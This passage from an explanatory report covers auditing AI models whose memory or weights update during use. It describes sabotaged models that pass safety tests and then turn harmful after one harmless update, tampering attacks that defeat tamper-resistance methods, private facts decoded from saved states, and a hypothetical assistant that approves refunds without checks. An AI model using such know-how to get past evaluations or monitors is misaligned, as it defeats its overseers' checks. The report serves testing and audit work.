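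The update made the models less safe without simply breaking them. A second judge rated the fragile Llama's AdvBench answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the average rose from 1.26 before the update to 4.65 after it. The fragile models in the privacy test also kept most of their general knowledge.

Further training on the same harmless Alpaca examples did not restore the fragile Llama's safety. After 200 steps, it still gave safe answers to only 18.5% of AdvBench requests.

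The maths problems had little effect at this step size, but another fragile Llama, built for steps ten times larger, scored 4.85 out of 5 for harm on AdvBench after one step on them. The method failed with steps ten times smaller. The resulting Llama answered only 54% of AdvBench requests safely before any update, and the update made almost no difference.

Bakman and colleagues also measured how much hidden content a model can hold, using random strings of text that it had to reproduce after an update but not before. As they raised the rank of a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.2 3B from 2 to 16, the maximum number of hidden strings grew roughly in proportion. This supports the prediction that a model with more trainable parameters can hold more hidden content. It is weaker evidence that a larger model can hold more, because the base model stayed the same size.

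### What the result does not rule out

Bakman and colleagues built their fragile models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. Ordinary training may not produce weights as extreme as those in the small example, because developers often use weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1).

Less extreme failures occur without sabotage. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) independently built models with a similar hidden weakness. They also tested an unmodified Llama 3.2 3B, which complied with 4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 11% to 43% after 2,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning.

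The result therefore matters most to a company that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust and then lets the model learn. A developer that trained its own model has less reason to suspect sabotage, but it still can't treat a test run without updates as a guarantee.

The fragile language models are not identical to the originals, so a tester who asks enough questions might detect them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a saboteur could add any fixed benchmark to the training data and make the model pass it. This is a good argument against relying on public benchmarks, but a less convincing one against private questions the saboteur has never seen.

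The theorem also does not limit tests that look at the weights. Anyone who can read (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) can see that the two models will learn differently. In a model with billions of weights, an inspector would need tools to find such differences. Bakman and colleagues call for such tools but do not provide them.

Testers can also run updates on a copy of the model, as in the protocol for interaction histories. One step is enough to expose the second model in the small example. But a tester who used only the maths problems at the smaller step size would have approved the fragile Llama, which failed after one step on everyday instructions.

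Tests run before the first update may not reveal differences in a session adapter's starting values. A LoRA adapter multiplies two thin matrices, A and B. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, whatever A contains. Making A ten times larger leaves the model's initial answers unchanged, but a plain gradient step then changes the effective parameters 100 times as much. Testers should therefore use the exact adapter, starting values and step size that the service will use.

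### Memory layers with a fixed update rule

The theorem does not directly apply to a memory layer that resets after each session, because its proof depends on tests that do not include the update, and a memory layer updates on the tester's questions too. By the fixed-program argument, if two such models respond identically to all inputs, including long ones, they also behave identically after any history. Unlimited input-output testing could therefore establish how the model behaves, but no one can test every history.

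Short tests can miss differences between memory layers. Suppose two delta-rule memories each hold a single number, start empty and use a writing strength of 0.5, with no decay. The first uses a key of 1 and a query of 1, while the second uses a key of 2 and a query of 0.5. After each writes the value 1 once, both return 0.5. After they write it again, the first returns 0.75 and the second returns 0, so a test needs two writes to detect the difference. Gated DeltaNet scales its keys to length one, which rules out this particular difference.

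Predicting the result of an update requires the weights as well as the update rule. In the small example, a tester could not predict 1.21 or 11.01 from the data, the step size and the gradient formula alone. A developer who has the weights still has to choose which inputs to try.

Titans and TTT-MLP are closer to the proof's setting because their memories are networks that learn by gradient descent. Someone could try to choose starting weights that make the first few writes unusually large, but these networks have a nonlinear function between their layers, which leaves fewer ways to rescale the weights without changing the answers. Their writes also affect the answers to longer inputs, which testers can observe.

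The theorem is most relevant when developers test a model with weight updates off and then release it with them on. This could happen with per-prompt training, session adapters or lasting updates to shared weights.

### Training models to stay safe under updates

If tests before an update can't guarantee safety, developers could try to train models that stay safe after updates. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model to make the attack fail.

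TAR and similar methods have done poorly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of harmful and harmless tampering, mostly fine-tuning. They searched for the most damaging settings that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. They then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed and convincing help). Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with extra protection, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

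TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected one. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Harmless fine-tuning still made models more harmful. One other method, CRL, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

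Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protection methods to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They cite an earlier review, which found that developers of such methods often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but the best result in outside researchers' tests was several hundred.

These attacks are harsher than most updates during use. The attacker in TamperBench controls the weights and can choose the data, the step size and the length of training, whereas a provider can fix the update rule and limit the number of steps. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a method called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Under the full-strength attack, every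 tuned model still scored at least 0.82.

The result for Qwen3 8B suggests that training could help when updates are few and mostly harmless. The training may offer less protection in a session with a hostile user, who can supply far more than 2% harmful text.

Rescaling the weights can also defend a model against fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that enlarges parts of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Fine-tuning then requires much smaller steps and takes longer. In the small example, the model with weights (10, 0.1) overshoots the correct answer of 2 when the step size is 0.1, but reaches 2.0002 when it is 0.01. The goal is to make the necessary steps so small that the computer's rounding wipes out the updates.

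Rosati and colleagues prove that their method slows training by someone who isn't trying to defeat it, but also that a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training by adding parameters. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the size of the model. The method also doesn't suit models that are meant to learn during use, because it slows useful updates as well as harmful ones.

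## Reading what a changing memory contains

Testing a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee how the model will behave afterwards, so auditors also have reason to look inside it. If its memory changes with every token, they need to find out what information the memory stores, which input that information came from, and whether the model uses it.

What a memory stores, which of its contents affect answers, and which inputs wrote them are separate questions. Suppose a memory holds two numbers, S = (3, 7), and every later query is (1, 0), so the memory always returns the first number, 3. Anyone who inspects S can read the 7, but changing it to 0 would not alter any answer. S also doesn't show where the 3 came from. If the memory adds up its writes, one input may have written 3, or one may have written 1 and another 2.

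Researchers usually read real memories by decoding. They collect states from many sessions, label each state with a fact about its session, and train a small classifier, called a decoder, to predict the label. If the decoder works on new sessions, the states contain information about the fact. But the decoder may rely on a part of the state that the model's queries never read, or on something that is only correlated with the fact. For example, if users who mention an illness also write longer messages, the decoder may be detecting message length.

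### Facts recovered from saved states

Past input is easier to recover from attention layers than from a recurrent state, because attention layers store a separate entry for every token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes an attack that searches the vocabulary for the token whose entry, computed on a local copy of the model, best matches the stored one. Each number in a recurrent state combines contributions from many tokens, so there are no separate entries to match.

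Even so, a small part of a recurrent state can reveal private information. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small hybrid model the histories of 128 invented people. Each history contained a private fact with four possible values and one of four rules for how the model should respond. They trained decoders on 96 people and tested them on the other 32, whose histories used different wording.

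With a random sample of 8,192 numbers, about 0.15% of the state, the decoders predicted the rule correctly every time. They predicted the fact correctly 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. The decoders received each number only in coarse form, as a whole number from 0 to 8. When the researchers used the training data to pick the most informative numbers, the decoders predicted the fact correctly 75% of the time using 32 of them.

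Fu and colleagues could still infer private information after the conversation had moved on to public subjects. In another test, they inferred the age of a text's author from a shared graphics processor's power consumption while the model answered later, public requests. A saved state therefore needs the same protection as the conversation that produced it.

None of these tests reconstructed a conversation. The decoders for facts and rules were trained on many labelled histories and chose among four options that the researchers already knew. An auditor looking for an unknown instruction has no such list.

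A decoder's failure is also hard to interpret. For two other rules in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, decoders were right for only 47 and 45 of 128 people, although the model followed the rules for 123 and 124. The sampled numbers may have missed the rules, the recurrent state may have held them in a form the decoders could not read, or the model may have relied on its attention layers.

### Whether the model uses what it stores

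Researchers test whether a model uses what its state contains by changing the state and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that differed only in private details such as a response rule. Before the next question, they replaced one conversation's recurrent state with the other's and left the attention entries unchanged. This changed how strongly the model favoured one answer over another, so the model was using something in the recurrent state.

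A swap shows only that some part of what the researchers swapped matters. *LatentPort* (2026), for example, transferred the state of a 4-billion-parameter hybrid model to a 9-billion-parameter one and found that the receiving model used information about the specific document. But the control swapped the whole state, so it does not show whether the recurrent matrices held that information.

A state can also contain information that the model can't retrieve. In the tests by Afendulev and colleagues described earlier, hybrid models limited to their recurrent state could not retrieve any facts, but Fu and colleagues decoded facts from the recurrent states of similar models. The comparison is loose, because the models differed and choosing between four options is easier than naming a stored value. Afendulev and colleagues also warn that their results show only how each kind of memory affects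 the answer, and a memory may contain information that doesn't affect it.

To test what the recurrent state contributes to recognition, researchers showed models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had been on it. With only the attention entries, the models correctly said no, but with only the recurrent state they often said yes. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", though rarely when only one of the two parts had appeared. The recurrent state seems to preserve themes and fragments without recording exactly which words occurred together. A model that relies mainly on this state may therefore give false answers when asked what it remembers.

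### Which input wrote it

For a gated delta memory, an investigator with a full record of the writes can calculate each one's contribution exactly. Let A_j stand for everything that token j does to the old memory:

A_j = a_j (I - b_j k_j k_j^T)

If the memory starts empty, it is then a sum with one term for each token:

S_t = Σ_i b_i v_i k_i^T A_(i+1) A_(i+2) … A_t

Each term is what one token wrote, reduced by the later gates and keys. In the earlier example, where address A ended at 6.25, the latest token contributed 4 and the remaining 2.25 came from whichever inputs had written the original 5.

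The calculation needs every key, value, gate and writing strength, either saved at the time or recomputed by replaying the session. The final matrix is not enough, because many different sets of writes can add up to the same matrix.

Even an exact calculation identifies only the token at which a write happened, and the information may have come from an earlier token. By the time a later layer writes to its memory, earlier layers have mixed information from previous tokens into the value it writes. Suppose a user writes "My manager is Priya." The write at the full stop could contain the name. To find out whether the name mattered, an investigator has to change it in the text and run the session again.

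### Earlier tools for Mamba

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, adapted two methods from research on transformers to a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model. The first, activation patching, looks for the places where a model's internal activations determine its answer. For example, the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". The researchers replaced the name with Pelé, copied one activation from the original run into the new one, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned:

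effect = (p_patched - p_changed) / (p_original - p_changed)

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the original run, 0.1 after the name is changed and 0.45 after the patch, the effect is 0.5. Across 400 facts, patches had strong effects at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. The output of the recurrent memory mattered mainly at the last token of the prompt in those later layers, much as attention does in transformers.

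The second method edits a fact by adding a small matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. A good edit changes the answer to the original prompt and to rewordings of it, without changing answers about similar facts. Edits to any of three weight matrices worked well in a range of early and middle layers. A successful edit shows that changing those weights is enough to change the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there.

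These edits changed slow weights, which hold facts from training. They do not show how to remove from the memory state something a user said an hour ago, even though an edit and a memory write are both a column vector multiplied by a row vector.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) studied how information moves between tokens. A Mamba layer's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so they could block the flow from one token to another by setting that contribution to zero. They tested 672 facts that all their models knew, blocking the flow from chosen tokens to the last token across nine layers at a time. Blocking the flow from the name of the fact's subject in the middle-to-late layers consistently made the correct answer less likely.

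Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the memory's channels had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking only the fastest-decaying third had little effect. The slow channels therefore carried most of the information that the models used about the subject.

When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from using its own contribution in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, even for facts where it had been low. This result remains unexplained. Blocking a flow of information can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a large effect doesn't always reveal what that flow normally does.

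#### The recall circuit

Koren and colleagues worked out a complete method of recall, but for a much simpler model. They trained one-layer versions of Mamba on lists such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", followed by queries such as "B", to which the right answer is 3. The model performs recall in these steps:

1. A short convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens, places each token beside the one before it, so that 3 arrives together with B.
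2. The layer compresses both tokens and writes the value 3 under the key B.
3. When B appears again, the layer compresses it in the same way and uses it as a query.
4. The query matches the stored key, and the output weights turn the result back into the token 3.

Koren and colleagues compare the memory to a hash table, which stores each item at an address calculated from its name. The model failed completely without the convolution.

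They could not check this explanation by looking for particular weights, because two matrices can change in ways that cancel out and leave the answers the same. Instead, they examined products of matrices that such changes don't affect, and these products closely matched the predicted pattern.

The slow weights also let the researchers read the memory. They multiplied its state on one side by the matrix that turns tokens into queries, and on the other by the matrix that turns the memory's output into tokens. This gives a table with a column for every possible query and a row for every possible answer, which is equivalent to running every query through the memory at once. The state itself looked random, but the table approximately showed the stored pairs.

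The study also predicts how reliable recall will be. In the simplified model, the probability of answering a single query correctly is about

Φ(√(N D / (F + N)) - √(2 ln V))

where N and D are the dimensions of the memory, F is the number of stored facts, V is the size of the vocabulary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, the formula gives about 97% for 16 facts and 44% for 64.

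The reading method depends on each token always producing the same query. In a large language model, earlier layers change the query for "B" depending on its context, so no single table covers all the queries the memory might receive. Full Mamba models followed a similar recall formula after the researchers adjusted a constant, which suggests a similar mechanism but doesn't show that their states can be read this way.

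### WriteSAE

Young developed WriteSAE, a sparse autoencoder, to analyse the memories of a released language model. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. The patterns in WriteSAE are matrices rather than the lists of numbers that ordinary sparse autoencoders use. Each matrix has the same form as a gated delta write, a column u multiplied by a row w^T, so a 128-by-128 pattern needs only 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

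Young trained the dictionaries on memory states from the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as it processed 5,000 web passages. The main dictionary covered one head in one layer and had 2,048 items, of which 316 were active on new text. Some of these were active in recognisable places, such as one on punctuation beside the numbers in a list and another on parts of names that the text had just introduced.

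#### The replacement test

A dictionary can describe a state accurately without showing what the model uses, so Young also tested the items inside the running model. At a position where an item was active, he ran the model three times from the same state:

- with the model's own write replaced by the most active item, scaled by its activation
- with the write deleted
- with the write replaced by a random matrix of the same form, scaled by the same amount

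He then measured how far each run's next-word probabilities were from the unmodified model's. The dictionary item came closer than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions across three layers. At 89.5% of positions, the item was closest, deletion second and the random matrix last.

The items won 92.4% of the comparisons, which is good evidence that they capture part of what the writes do, but this figure doesn't measure how accurately they reproduced the writes. In the middle layer, the median error with an item was 37% of the error from deletion. In the other two layers it was more than 70%, so the replacement recovered less than 30% of what deletion had lost.

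One item passed the test despite having almost no similarity to the model's own writes. It did less damage than deletion 93.3% of the time because it was normally active at a very low strength. When Young enlarged it to the size of a normal write, it did about 13 times as much damage as deletion.

The items' column-times-row shape also made little difference in this model. Young trained an ordinary dictionary on the same states and converted its items to the nearest matrices of that shape. At the main head, the two methods scored within about 0.1 percentage points of each other.

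#### Predicting and changing the next word

The formula given earlier multiplies four numbers: the size of a change to the memory, the product of the gates since then, the change's match with a later query, and its match with a word. If these are 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 10, the word's score rises by 0.2, which increases its odds by about 22% if nothing else changes. Across eight dictionary items, the formula's median R-squared (the share of variation it explains) was 0.98.

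Young also removed one item's contribution at 150 positions where it was active, and the probability of the word it affected most fell by a median of about 11%. Adding the same item at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no clear effect. An item's effect depends on the text around it, so an auditor cannot give it one fixed meaning.

The table shows how the main results carried over to other models.

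| Test | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | Mamba-2, 370 million | Qwen3.5, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item closer than deletion | 92.4% of 4,851 positions | 88.1% of 2,500 | 48% of 600 |
| R-squared of the formula | 0.98 | -0.07 | -0.05 |
| Effect of memory edits on the text | Chosen words ranked 100–1,000 appeared in every continuation, up from a third | None in 3,600 trials | A third fewer line breaks; no change in capitalised words |

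A negative R-squared means the formula predicted worse than using the average. Young treats Mamba-2's writes as having a different shape and uses a different kind of dictionary for that model. However, *SinkState* (2026) describes Mamba-2 as using the same column-times-row write with a simpler way of forgetting. Some of the failures on Mamba-2 may therefore come from the choice of dictionary.

The failure on the larger Qwen model matters more for auditing. That model did no better than chance in the replacement test, although its dictionary described the states with about a quarter of the smaller model's error. Young suggests that training should reward dictionary items for matching individual writes as well as for describing the state. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the models people use are far larger than 4 billion parameters.

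Even in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edits raised the share of continuations containing the chosen word only from 8.3% to 25.0% across all four groups of words, and they never worked for words unrelated to the context.

The dictionaries are also unstable. When Young repeated the training with different random starting values, fewer than 1% of the items had a close match in the new dictionary, although the numbers of items in the two broad classes he identified stayed similar. Two auditors with the same model and data could therefore produce almost entirely different lists of items. If a regulator approved a monitor that watched a specific item, the approval would apply only to the dictionary that item came from.

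### Memories that are small neural networks

All these methods rely on a memory that works like a table or a sum. In TTT-MLP and Titans, however, the memory is a neural network, and storing a fact may change weights in every layer.

*Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an update works. The memory first predicts a value from the key. The update rule calculates the error and uses it to change the last layer, then passes the error back through that layer's weights to calculate the change to the layer before it. Each layer's write therefore depends on what the other layers already contain.

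In the two-weight model from the previous section, with an input of 1 and a step size of 0.1, an error of 1 moves each weight by a tenth of the other weight's value. Each weight moves by 0.11 if earlier text has left both at 1.1, and by 0.12 if it has left both at 1.2. The same input is stored differently depending on what came before, so an investigator can no longer write the memory as a sum in which each value has a fixed share.

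Two memories that give the same answers can learn differently, as the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) did, so an auditor who wants to predict the next update needs to know the weights as well as the function they compute. Comparing weights can also make two memories look different when they give the same answers. This is less of a problem when comparing two sessions of one model, because both start from the same weights.

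In tests by Tang and colleagues, adding layers to the memory tended to make language models worse, while a single layer with a nonlinear function helped. Their best design performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet at up to 1.45 billion parameters. If this holds for larger models, developers could choose a shallower memory that is easier to read without losing much performance.

One experiment provides only weak evidence about whether Titans can retrieve the facts it stores. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) trained a small Titans memory on 10, 25 or 50 facts. They report that it memorised all of them but answered correctly only 0–40% of the time on open-ended questions and 45–85% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

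These results fit the distinction between storage and use, but the test was a minor part of a paper that promotes an external database as an alternative. The researchers counted facts as memorised once the training error fell to its target, and did not decode them separately. The poor recall could also result from how they built or queried the memory.

### Following safety features through updates

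For safety, an auditor would most like to know whether a memory update has weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Researchers can find this tendency in ordinary activations by comparing the averages for harmful and harmless requests, which gives a refusal direction, or by using sparse autoencoders to find more specific features. No published work seems to have tracked such features through a long series of memory updates.

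A monitor that tracks only active features could miss features that have been suppressed. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) reduce refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Others make the features behind refusal less active. The paper proposes a score that also identifies features a jailbreak has suppressed. A memory state might suppress these features too, although the paper doesn't test this.

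Researchers could study the question with existing methods. Using snapshots from a long session, as in the earlier testing protocol, they would measure the refusal direction and the answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. If refusals became weaker, they could restore the earlier memory state, keep everything else the same, and see whether the refusals returned. They would need to recalculate the refusal direction for each snapshot, because a direction measured at release may no longer separate refusals from other answers after the memory has changed.

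### What an auditor could learn today

Suppose a customer service assistant has started approving refunds without checks. Its operator has the slow weights, the full interaction history and a snapshot of the model's state, including the attention entries. An auditor can load copies of the snapshot and submit new refund requests to see whether the behaviour persists. The auditor can then replace the recurrent state with one from a similar session in which the assistant still made checks. If the checks return, the recurrent state contributed to the failure.

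To find the cause, the auditor can replay the session without some of the documents the assistant read. If only one of 20 documents is responsible, removing half of the remaining candidates each time will identify it in at most five replays. If several documents have the same effect, removing one changes nothing, and the search takes longer.

An auditor with only part of the state can use a decoder to test specific suspicions, but when the problem is rare, many of the decoder's warnings will be false. Suppose one in every 1,000 sessions contains a harmful instruction, and a decoder correctly classifies 90% of the sessions that contain it and 90% of those that don't. Among 1,000 sessions, it would raise about 100 false alarms and probably catch the one real case, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could still help an auditor decide which sessions to replay first.

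An auditor without the slow weights can interpret little of a saved state unless they have many labelled states from the same model. Even with the weights and the history, no current method can list everything that a large model's memory contains. An auditor who finds no harmful instruction has evidence only about the instructions and behaviours they tested for.

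## Records, rollback and limits on updates

An auditor can replay a session or swap memory states only if the operator kept the right records. Auditability here means being able to reconstruct the system that gave a harmful answer and find out which inputs mattered. Suppose an assistant that updates its memory throughout a session gives a customer dangerous instructions in its 40th answer. The released weights are not enough to investigate this, because the first 39 exchanges had already changed the memory.

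### What a replay needs

To replay the session, the auditor needs:

- the starting weights, including the initial values of any memory or adapter
- the exact version of the update rule, with its step sizes
- every input in order, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and the results of searches
- the model's own outputs
- the random seeds, which fix the random numbers used to choose among likely words
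- the numerical settings, such as the number format, the type and number of processors, and how the software grouped its calculations

An auditor who has the recorded outputs can feed the original 39 answers back in and compare only the 40th. Otherwise, the model has to write all 39 again, and one different word in the first answer can change everything after it. The seeds do not prevent this because they make the random choice of words repeatable but do not remove the numerical differences between runs, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

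### Why a replay can diverge

These differences come from rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because it doesn't keep enough digits to store the 0.1 in such a large number. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions slightly affects its results.

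Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. But servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Other users' traffic can therefore change an answer without passing any of their information into it.

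Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

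Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in a 32-bit format. In one example from the 16-bit runs, the most likely next word was "know" under one combination (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" under another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know").

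Once two answers to the same request differ by a token, they rarely match again. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers a model gave when it processed requests alone with its answers to the same requests on a shared server. The answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, but almost no tokens matched after the first difference.

Models can produce repeatable output, but this slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. Gond and colleagues found that if one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, the server's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because all 11 had to use the slower calculations. Their alternative generates text quickly, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and goes back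 to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back. An operator can switch this on for selected requests but can't know in advance which sessions will need an investigation.

Session adapters are harder to replay than memory layers because they learn through gradient steps. A common implementation of attention computes the gradient by adding numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish, so the gradient can vary even with the same machine and batch. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a remedy for ordinary training. The trainer records which way certain intermediate results were rounded, and an auditor with a different type of GPU rounds them the same way. This gave identical results for GPT-2, an early language model, on three types of GPU.

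*FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to recurrent memories. Its software logs the points where the original run rounded the memory, and the replayed memory matched the original in every bit. Even with an exact copy of the memory, only 92% of the model's outputs were identical to those of standard software, because rounding elsewhere in the model still varied with the batch.

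An inexact replay can still show which inputs mattered if the auditor repeats it. If the model gives dangerous instructions in 70 of 100 replays of the unchanged session, but in only 5 of 100 replays without one of the documents, that document almost certainly contributed. If the model gives dangerous instructions in only 1 of 100 replays of the unchanged session, the original answer may have been an unlikely result of random word choice, and 100 replays without the document would show very little about the document's effect.

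### Snapshots

Attention layers keep separate entries for each token, so software can return to an earlier point by deleting the later entries. A recurrent layer overwrites its state, and *HiState* (2026) explains that the state after token 7 cannot be cut back to the state after token 5. Without a snapshot saved at token 5, the operator has to recompute that state from the start.

Each copy is small. A model with 18 memory layers, 16 heads per layer and a 128-by-128 matrix in each head stores about 4.7 million numbers in these matrices (18 × 16 × 128 × 128). At two bytes per number, one copy takes 9.4 MB. The table shows the storage needed for a session of 100,000 tokens.

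| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| The text, at four bytes per token | 0.4 MB |
| One snapshot at the end | 9.4 MB |
| A snapshot every 1,000 tokens | 944 MB |
| A snapshot after every token | 944 GB |

Text takes so little storage that an operator can keep all of it, along with occasional snapshots of the model's weights. If the operator saves a snapshot every 1,000 tokens and a harmful answer begins at token 80,300, an auditor has to replay only the 300 tokens after the last snapshot. The auditor can also check that the replay is accurate by starting from the snapshot at token 79,000, replaying to token 80,000 and comparing the result with the snapshot saved there.

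Real snapshots can be larger. Wang and Wang give a size of 49.1 MiB (about 51 MB) for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which has 24 memory layers and stores each number in four bytes. Their software also logs the inputs to the memory layers, at 363 KiB per token, so the log outgrows a snapshot after about 139 tokens. Rebuilding the memory from the log takes about 4 microseconds per token, compared with 54 for running the whole model. The log also contains the keys, values and gate inputs that an auditor needs to calculate what each token contributed. An operator doesn't have to store the log permanently, since a replay from the nearest snapshot can produce it for a suspicious passage.

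Some software already takes snapshots, but it does so to save time. *Tandem* (2026) describes how llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on personal devices, saves the recurrent state at the start or end of users' messages and keeps a limited number of copies. When space runs out, Wang and Wang's software readily discards an older copy if a later one from the same conversation exists. The later copy is enough to continue the conversation, but the older one may be the last saved before the harm began. An operator that wants to investigate accidents therefore needs a separate rule for what to keep.

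A snapshot must include everything that affects the next answer: the memory matrices, the attention entries, the last few inputs to each memory layer's short convolution, any session adapter and, in Titans, the running surprise. A text memory is easier to handle because an operator can read what changed, whereas comparing two memory matrices gives only a list of changed numbers. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that saves its complete state with Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of files, so an operator can restore any earlier version and list the facts added since.

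Records are also hard to add afterwards. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, auditing and rollback tend to fail together when the system has not recorded each memory's source. An auditor can then inspect the memory's current contents but cannot trace how they led to a past action.

### Restoring an earlier state

Restoring a snapshot can leave parts of the later session in place. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests on seven families of open models in which the software abandoned one branch of a conversation but kept that branch's attention entries on the server. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these entries changed a decision that was supposed to be protected, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. An auditor who checked only the text log would have missed the cause.

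A full rollback has to cover the conversation, stored notes, attention entries, recurrent state and adapter together. Deleting only the adapter was not enough in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Rollback cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email. Holding such actions until a check is complete makes the agent slower, but it reduced irreversible mistakes in research that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites.

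The operator should also record the rollback. Otherwise, a later investigator may replay the session correctly up to the rollback and then continue from the wrong state. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends noting when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used and what they decided. Before the system returns to use, the record should link the new version to a fresh evaluation and a named approval.

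### Privacy and separation between users

Fu and colleagues used decoders to show that snapshots contain private information, so deleting a transcript while keeping its snapshots does not delete the conversation. Keeping both for years would help with harm discovered late, but it would also give thieves more to steal. Storage cost is another reason to limit how long they are kept, since a million sessions a day with 20 of the 9.4 MB snapshots each would add about 189 TB daily.

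An operator can keep a hash of each snapshot for longer than the snapshot itself. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. The operator can use it to confirm that nobody has altered a snapshot, but not to restore a deleted one. A hash is also a poor test of a replay unless the replay is exact, because a harmless rounding difference changes the hash as much as a serious error does.

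While the model is running, separation between users depends on the software. *DeltaLog* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each active request has its own slot for the state of each recurrent layer. If the software assigns the wrong slot, or fails to clear one before reusing it, one user could get a memory shaped by another's conversation. Testers can look for these faults by putting an unusual secret in one session, reusing its slot for a second session, and checking whether the second session starts from the same state as it would on a newly started server.

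Wang and Wang's software deliberately shares one saved starting state among requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. This is safe for a model with fixed slow weights, because the same text produces the same state apart from rounding. If each user has a different adapter, the same text produces different states, so the software must match the adapter as well as the text.

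### Deleting one person's influence

Deletion is simple if a person's data changed only their own adapter or memory. It is harder if the data changed shared weights. Subtracting the change it made does not work, because later updates depended on that change. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each user's value. Ana supplies 8, which moves the weight to 4, and Ben then supplies 2, which moves it to 3. Ana's update added 4, so subtracting it leaves -1. But if Ana had never used the model, Ben's update would have raised the weight from 0 to 1 instead of lowering it from 4 to 3.

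An operator can remove one user's update exactly by restoring a snapshot from before it and repeating every later update from other users. If the removed update was the 200th of 10,000, that means repeating 9,800. The operator could instead divide the users into 100 groups, each with its own adapter, so that a deletion requires repeating at most about 100 updates, but no adapter would then learn from users in other groups. Both methods require the operator to store other users' conversations so that it can repeat their updates.

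### Limiting what can change

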